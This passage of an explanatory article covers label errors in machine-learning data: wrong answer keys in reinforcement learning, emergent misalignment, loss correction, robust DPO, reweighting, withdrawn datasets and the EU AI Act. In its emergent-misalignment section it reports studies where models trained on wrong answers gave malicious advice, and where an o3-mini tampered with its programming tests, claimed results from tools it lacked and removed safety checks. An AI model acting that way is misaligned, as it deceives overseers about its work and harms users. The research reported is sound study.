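The models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the user had written in AAE. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Developers should ask AAE speakers what they prefer instead of assuming that a reply ought to match the prompt. The cause of the lower accuracy is also unclear. The datasets used to train these reward models contain little AAE, so the models may have seen too few examples, whether or not annotators mislabelled any.

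### How a wrong answer key rewards the wrong answer

For mathematics, programming and other tasks with definite answers, developers can do without a reward model. The language model attempts each question several times, and a program compares each attempt with the answer key or runs tests on it. This is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A widely used version, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earns reward R_i, its *advantage* is

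$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where G is the number of attempts and std is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, but the answer key lists 14. The model makes four attempts and answers 12, 12, 12 and 14. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

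| Attempt | Reward with the wrong key | Advantage | Reward with the right key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 14 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

The wrong answer key reverses every sign, so training makes the three correct solutions less likely and the mistaken one, along with its reasoning, more likely.

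If the model had answered 12 in all four attempts, every reward and every advantage would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does damage only when the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. When matches are rarer, each one pushes the model more strongly toward that answer. If only one of 16 attempts matches, its advantage is +3.87. Keys that contain common mistakes, such as a forgotten minus sign, are likely to match the model's answers more often than keys with arbitrary typing errors.

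### What wrong keys cost in mathematics and database queries

Several studies in 2025 suggested that models tolerate wrong answer keys surprisingly well. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong mathematical answers performed within 5 percent of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in that training data and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and other answers were in a format that the checking program didn't recognise.

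Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to find all the valid answers to each problem, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong data, which left 12,769 problems with truly wrong keys. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a standard test, than the same model trained on correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box.

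The wrong keys in this experiment were mistakes the model had made before training, so it could match them easily. With them, it earned more than twice as much reward during training as it did with correct keys. Given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training. Using random whole numbers as keys did even more damage and left the model worse than when it started. This may be because training strongly reinforced the few attempts that matched by chance.

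Shao and colleagues suggested that this kind of training mostly draws out reasoning that the model learned in pretraining. Zhu and Kang's results are compatible with that, since rewarding the format alone also improved the model's scores, but they refute the further inference that the quality of the answer keys hardly matters.

In another opposing study, Lv and colleagues found large gains even with up to 40 percent of the rewards flipped at random. Zhu and Kang object that a checking program with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. With 40 percent of rewards flipped at random, a correct answer still earns a reward 60 percent of the time and a wrong one only 40 percent, so training favours the correct answer on average. With a wrong key, the correct answer never earns a reward. Lv and colleagues' result is therefore relevant to a checking program that fails unpredictably,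 but it is weak evidence about the effect of wrong keys.

When 10 percent of the answer keys were wrong, accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points. When half were wrong, five training methods designed to be more stable or more tolerant of noise made no consistent difference, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct keys.

Zhu and Kang also tested natural errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62 percent. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set that other people had corrected. This result is more useful to developers because nobody planted the errors and the models were large. But few datasets have errors in over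 half of their answers, so the loss would probably be smaller elsewhere.

### Wrong answers in one field, bad behaviour in others

Some wrong answers change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, as well as damaging the skill being trained. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect.

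Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, it produced one set of correct answers, one with obvious errors and one with subtle errors. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. Copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on wrong answers in any of the fields often gave malicious, illegal or unethical advice. One copy trained only on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

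The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with rewards instead of examples. The grader rewarded inaccurate answers, and this model also became broadly misaligned. In a related test, another o3-mini model learned to tamper with the tests for its programming tasks because the grader didn't detect the tampering. The second model scored zero on the main misalignment measure, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that slowed a task.

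To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the set. The researchers had also identified a direction in the model's activations associated with the speech of immoral characters. Activity along it rose with only 5 percent bad data, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. They warn that 25 percent isn't a safe limit, since other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of malicious data.

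The share of wrong answers alone is also a poor predictor of how misaligned a model becomes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to estimate how much each of 5,900 wrong answers contributed to misalignment. They checked the estimates by retraining on selected answers, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Training on one selection of 5 percent of the data, about 295 answers, made 20 percent of the model's test replies misaligned, while another selection of the same size made as many as 60 percent misaligned.

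The effect of removing data also depended on which answers were removed. Training on all the bad career advice gave a rate of about 45 percent. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, removing a random fifth barely changed it, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The most influential answers differed between models, so a list made for one model would be less useful for another.

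Detecting bad advice was a different task from predicting its effect on the model. In a dataset with equal amounts of good and bad advice, a safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Filtering by influence scores still changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

### Why ordinary label errors are a different case

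In these experiments, a language model was instructed to write the bad answers, and they were wrong in a consistent way. Ordinary label errors are mostly scattered among correct answers and made by people trying to label correctly. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on natural data, including poor answers to mathematics questions and insecure functions from real software. Some of these models gave misaligned replies, but those models were also incoherent. After the researchers excluded models that often rambled, under 1 percent of replies were misaligned for every dataset. Training on bad data gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on good data of the same kind, and the internal signal hardly changed.

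Human mistakes are not always so harmless. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Errors may explain that difference, but they probably don't explain the harm from the upvoted answers. Training on text unlike a model's own may weaken its earlier safety training, which would also fit the incoherence that Wang and colleagues saw with both good and bad human data.

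It is also unclear how broad the effect is. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. After training, the model tended to reply more maliciously to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 model-dataset combinations. Distance made no such difference when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character.

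The format of the data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment on the usual test questions fell by 52.5 percent on average. Those questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, so they may exaggerate the danger of bad advice and understate that of bad code.

For a developer with an ordinary dataset, the main worry is therefore a large batch of similar errors, such as subtly wrong health answers from one careless supplier, so it makes sense to check each supplier and subject separately. Wang and colleagues recommend prioritising data used near the end of training. To find out whether the errors affect behaviour, the developer can train one copy of the model on the original answers and another on corrected answers to the same questions, then test both on prompts that do and don't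 resemble the training data. Without the copy trained on corrected answers, the developer could blame wrong answers for damage that any further training would have done.

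## Choosing between relabelling, deleting and training around bad labels

A developer who finds bad labels can replace them, delete them, or keep them and change the training to account for them. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the labels. Relabelling with better annotators won't fix a category that is itself insulting, and deleting a few hundred records won't help if every label in the dataset measures the wrong thing.

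| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive category | Delete it from the list and from every copy of the data | Reviewers' time and some lost examples | The model still produces the word, or can no longer describe a group at all |
| Scattered wrong labels | Correct them, or drop those that reviewers can't settle | Reading each suspicious example | A fresh random sample from some group has as many errors as before |
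| Poor proxy | Record a different quantity | New data, and sometimes a wait for outcomes | People with the same score still differ by group on an independent measure |
| Labels skewed by annotators or instructions | Collect them again with clearer instructions or better-informed annotators | Paying for every label twice | The new labels differ from experts' labels in the same direction |

Settling the categories and the quantity first makes sense, because corrected labels are wasted if the developer later discards the whole column. After that, the choice depends mostly on money. If three annotators each spend 30 seconds on a comment and earn $20 an hour, relabelling 100,000 comments would cost $50,000, while checking the 5,000 most suspicious would cost $2,500. The cheaper option suits scattered errors. But if most annotators misread a dialect, a detector may flag few of the errors, and relabelling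 every comment in that dialect would be a better use of the money.

Correcting a label keeps the example in the dataset, so it is usually better than dropping the example when reviewers can agree on the answer. Zhu and Kang had one researcher propose each correction to their database queries and a second check it. The two disagreed on only 2 of 600 examples, and a third researcher helped settle both. Dropping an example makes sense when its answer can't be recovered, such as when a photograph is too blurred to judge.

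### How automatic cleaning can harm a minority

Some developers let software delete or change every label it flags. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Guha and colleagues showing that automated cleaning can make models less fair, and a study by Ni and colleagues in which many repair algorithms seemed to introduce more errors than they fixed.

One cause is that correct labels for unusual people look like mistakes. Suppose a lender's records come mostly from salaried workers, among whom a low recorded income usually means default. The records also include 100 self-employed people with low recorded incomes, 70 of whom repaid. A model trained mainly on salaried workers predicts that all 100 will default, so a detector flags the 70 correct "repaid" labels. If the software deletes those 70 records, only the 30 defaulters remain, and later models can't learn from these records that most such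 applicants repay. Cleaning the test set in the same way would hide the damage, because it would also remove the people the model gets wrong.

Cleaning can also widen a gap without removing any correct labels, if the detector finds most of one group's errors and few of another's.

The evidence is better for correction by people. Zhu and Kang trained models on hand-corrected queries, and all of them beat the models trained on the originals. Jackson and colleagues offer their 15 deliberately corrupted datasets for testing cleaning tools, but their own experiments compared only models and training methods.

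Before deleting anything, a developer should count the flagged labels by group and by answer, and have people read a sample from each. Training a comparison model with the same number of examples deleted at random also helps. A slight rise in accuracy proves little, since Jackson and colleagues found that adding a few wrong labels sometimes produced a slight, statistically insignificant rise too.

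### Correcting the loss when flip rates are known

A developer who knows how often annotators get each true answer wrong can leave the labels alone and adjust the loss, so that the errors cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive the adjustment for two possible labels. As before, let a be the share of true negatives recorded as positive, and b the share of true positives recorded as negative. If ℓ₊ is the ordinary loss for a positive label and ℓ₋ the loss for a negative one, the corrected losses are

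$$\tilde{\ell}_+ = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_+ - b\,\ell_-}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_- = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_- - a\,\ell_+}{1-a-b}$$

In the earlier lender example, clerks record 30 percent of repayers as defaulters but never record defaulters as repayers, so b is 0.3 and a is 0. Suppose the model gives a true repayer a 0.9 probability of repaying.

| Recorded label | Share of true repayers | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
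|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 70% | 0.11 | −0.84 |
| Defaulted | 30% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.11 |

The corrected average of 0.11 equals the loss the model would have had with accurate labels. The negative figure makes each recorded repayer count for more, to make up for the repayers the clerks missed. A model trained with the correction therefore learns the true repayment rate of 0.7 instead of the recorded 0.49.

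On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods classified over 88 percent of examples correctly even with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. But the correction needs more data, because dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies chance variation in the labels. If a and b are both 0.4, the divisor is only 0.2.

### Robust DPO for preference labels

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation. If annotators reverse a share ε of all comparisons, the corrected loss is

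$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss with w recorded as the better answer, and L(l, w) is the loss with the two answers swapped.

DPO scores each answer by how much training has raised its probability. Suppose the good answer is 2 points ahead. As in the earlier reward-model example, a correct label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12, and a flipped one pushes them together with a strength of 0.88. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the average push is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.88 = −0.08, so ordinary DPO shrinks the gap when it should widen it. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the strength of every push, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. Here that adds 0.33. Each flipped label then pushes harder in the wrong direction, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones four to one, so the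 average push becomes +0.12, the same as with clean labels.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40 percent of the preferences. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with robust DPO and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with an assumed flip rate of 10 percent, robust DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO. In theory, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean data, where ε is the flip rate. It needs 2.8 times as many when a fifth of the labels are flipped, and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

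### What happens when flip rates are unknown or uneven

Real datasets don't come with flip rates, so developers have to estimate them. In the lending example, where the true repayment rate is 70 percent, a developer who guessed that b was 0.2 would calculate a rate of 61 percent, and one who guessed 0.4 would calculate 82 percent. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the flip rates by cross-validation in their experiments, but if the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels, tuning can favour the rates that best reproduce those errors. It is safer to estimate the rates by rechecking a sample of the labels. If the sample included 300 true repayers, the margin of error on b would be about 5 percentage points, and the corrected repayment rate would be between about 65 and 76 percent.

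Using a correct average error rate can still do harm if the rate differs between people. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60 percent of each group repays. Clerks make no errors for group A but record 40 percent of group B's repayers as defaulters, so b, the share of all repayers recorded as defaulters, is 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
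| Recorded rate | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| Corrected with the average flip rate | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Corrected with each group's own flip rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Correcting with the average error rate widens the gap, because it raises both groups' rates by the same proportion and group A's rate was already right. Using a separate error rate for each group solves this example, but it would fail in the same way if the clerks' errors were concentrated in one neighbourhood within group B.

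Preference labels are harder to correct because robust DPO's formula treats a minority opinion as an error. If 60 percent of users prefer one answer and a developer assumes a flip rate of 39 percent, the share of labels that confident learning flagged in HH-RLHF, the training target for that answer rises to about 95 percent. And if 70 percent of annotators choose a worse answer because it is longer, assuming a flip rate of 20 percent lowers the target for the better answer from 30 percent to 17.

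In Zhu and Kang's experiments, a related correction for answer keys was among the methods that didn't help, even though they gave it the true error rate. An overall error rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong keys. On the database queries, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 percent less accurate than those trained on corrected data, and the correction lowered one large model's accuracy.

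### Reweighting a group's labels

Another way to train around bad labels is to make some examples count for more. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, multiply the loss on each example from the affected group by a weight:

$$w_{\text{positive}} = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

Their procedure starts with λ at zero, trains a model, and compares its rate of positive predictions for the group with its rate for everyone. If the group's rate is too low, the procedure raises λ and trains again. Suppose 60 percent of a group repay but only 48 percent are recorded as repaying. When e^λ reaches 1.625, each recorded repayer has a weight of 0.62 and each recorded defaulter 0.38, so recorded repayers make up 60 percent of the group's total weight.

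The method needs no flip rate, but it makes two strong assumptions. First, it assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness rule, which here means that all groups repay equally often. If the group's true rate were 48 percent, the method would still raise it. Second, it assumes that whoever assigned the labels stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. Mathematically, this means that the bias changed the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group.

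Clerks who miss a fifth of repayers don't fit the second assumption exactly. An applicant with a 90 percent chance of repaying has a 72 percent chance of being labelled a repayer, and one with a 30 percent chance has a 24 percent chance. The weights raise these to 81 and 34 percent, so the model underrates the safest applicants and overrates the riskiest. A lender with a 50 percent cut-off would still make nearly the right decisions, but one that set interest rates from the probabilities would overcharge the group's safest borrowers.

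Jiang and Nachum tested the reweighting method on MNIST by relabelling a random fifth of the training digits as 2. Accuracy on clean test images was 88.2 percent with ordinary training, 96.2 percent with reweighting and 97.9 percent with the original labels. But they set the method's target share of 2s to the correct value, a tenth, and developers with biased data rarely have that kind of information. They also tried the method on standard fairness datasets, with these results when the goal was equal rates of positive predictions.

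| Task | Gap before | Gap after | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 7.7 points | 1.4 points | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Income | 11.7 points | 0.4 points | 14.2% | 16.5% |
| Reoffending | 20.5 points | 1.6 points | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Neighbourhood crime | 42.1 points | 1.1 points | 11.6% | 30.1% |

The errors in the last row are disagreements with the recorded labels, so they are not necessarily a reason to reject the method. If those labels are biased, some of the extra "errors" are corrections. Estimating how many would require a sample of trustworthy labels.

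Jiang and Nachum prefer reweighting examples to changing their labels, partly because a court might regard changing labels to balance groups as training on falsified data. Correcting a label that reviewers have found to be wrong is easier to defend.

The choice of fairness rule also affects whether training can work around bad labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that when some of a group's positives are recorded as negatives, and the bias isn't too severe, requiring a model to find an equal share of each group's recorded positives can recover the best classifier. Requiring equal false positive rates as well can rule that classifier out. Suppose a group has 600 repayers and 400 defaulters, and clerks recorded 120 of the repayers as defaulters. A perfect model approves all 600 repayers, but according to the records it has approved 120 of 520 defaulters, a false positive rate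 of 23 percent. In a group with accurate records, its rate would be zero.

Jackson and colleagues also found reason for caution when they tested fairness-aware models on data with biased noise. They identified for the models which features the noise affected. The best of these models changed little when the researchers added the noise, but even on the original data its AUC was about 24 percent lower than that of a leading boosting model. With more complex errors, these models helped only if the fairness rule covered the group whose labels were wrong.

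### Why a withdrawn dataset stays in use

Taking a dataset offline, as the makers of Tiny Images did, stops new downloads from the official source but does not remove existing copies. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined papers that cited controversial collections of people's images, including DukeMTMC (video from cameras on a university campus) and MS-Celeb-1M (faces from the web), both of which their makers had withdrawn after complaints. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising press coverage of such research, says that the datasets remained in circulation and that hundreds of papers relied on models trained on them. It discusses making an independent organisation responsible for how people use a dataset, but says that probably no one would fund one.

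Derived datasets stay in use even longer. CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, and researchers were still testing error detectors on CIFAR-10 in 2026, six years after Tiny Images was withdrawn. The faulty labels didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, because it has its own labels for ten harmless categories such as "cat" and "truck". But new labels would not fix a dataset of faces collected without consent. An auditor therefore needs to know why a dataset was withdrawn and whether the reason also applies to datasets derived from it.

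Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on part of LAION-5B before LAION withdrew the dataset. Dataset makers can limit the damage by giving each release a version number and publishing the identifiers of whatever they removed, so that users can delete the same items from their own copies.

### Repairing a model that has already learned from bad labels

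The easiest repair is to move the cut-off, which takes no retraining. Natarajan and colleagues show that if flip rates depend only on the true answer, the best classifier for the faulty labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cut-off. A cut-off of 50 percent becomes (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of true negatives labelled positive and b is the share of true positives labelled negative. The lender whose clerks miss 30 percent of repayers (b = 0.3, a = 0) should therefore approve anyone whose score is above 35 percent. Like loss correction, this method is weaker when flip rates vary between people. Separate cut-offs for each group could help, though the law may forbid them.

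When a category is offensive, the developer can immediately block the model from outputting that label. This protects users while the developer prepares a better model, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from the category's examples.

Further fine-tuning on corrected examples takes more resources, but it can change the model's behaviour itself. Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers until they became broadly misaligned, then found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. That is encouraging for language models, though good behaviour on test questions doesn't prove that the earlier training has no remaining effect. The developer should test the repaired model on each affected group, and on unrelated tasks in case the new training has weakened other skills.

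Retraining from scratch on corrected data is the most reliable repair. For a model that predicts loan repayments or hospital costs, this may take minutes, so there is little reason to use a less reliable method. If the labels were a poor proxy for the intended quantity, retraining is usually the only option, because the model learned to predict the wrong thing. For a large language model, repeating pretraining may be too expensive, so the realistic choice is to repeat only the later stages. In either case, the new training data shouldn't include labels that the old model assigned, or the new model will learn the old one's mistakes.

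### An acceptance test for repaired labels

After a repair, the developer needs evidence that enough of the labels are now right. A simple test is to draw a random sample from each group and have qualified reviewers label it without seeing the recorded answers. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent items is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent for 100 items and an error rate of 3 percent. Finding no errors in 100 items therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is under 3 percent. Zhu and Kang reasoned this way after inspecting 100 of GPT-5's decisions about mathematics answers and finding no mistakes.

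Samples with a few errors also give an upper limit, again with 95 percent confidence.

| Errors found | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

A small sample takes less work to check but often leads the developer to reject good data. If 1 percent of a group's labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. With a sample of 300, the developer can allow three errors and still keep the limit under 3 percent, and the same data would pass about 65 percent of the time.

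The developer should set the sample size and the pass mark in advance. If the data fail, the next test needs a new sample, because the old one no longer represents the rest of the data once its errors are corrected. Repeating the test or testing many groups gives bad data more chances to pass by luck. If five groups each had an error rate of 3 percent, the chance that at least one of them passed a test allowing no errors in 100 items would be about 22 percent. Raising the sample to 152 items per group, still with no errors allowed, brings that chance below 5 percent.

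A rare label needs its own sample. If 2 percent of a group's comments are labelled toxic, 100 random comments will include about two with that label, so the test could miss a serious problem with it. The limit also holds only if the reviewers don't share the original annotators' mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require checks of this kind for some systems. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. It requires suitable practices for collecting and preparing the data, including annotation, labelling and cleaning. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, which is directly relevant to proxy labels. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take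 appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

Article 10 sets no maximum error rate. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves developers to guess how much effort to find and reduce bias is enough. A developer could reasonably keep the annotators' instructions, their individual answers, the reasons for each deletion and the acceptance results for each group, but the article doesn't guarantee that these records would satisfy a regulator.

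These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in the Act's eight high-risk areas, without changing the rules on data. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.
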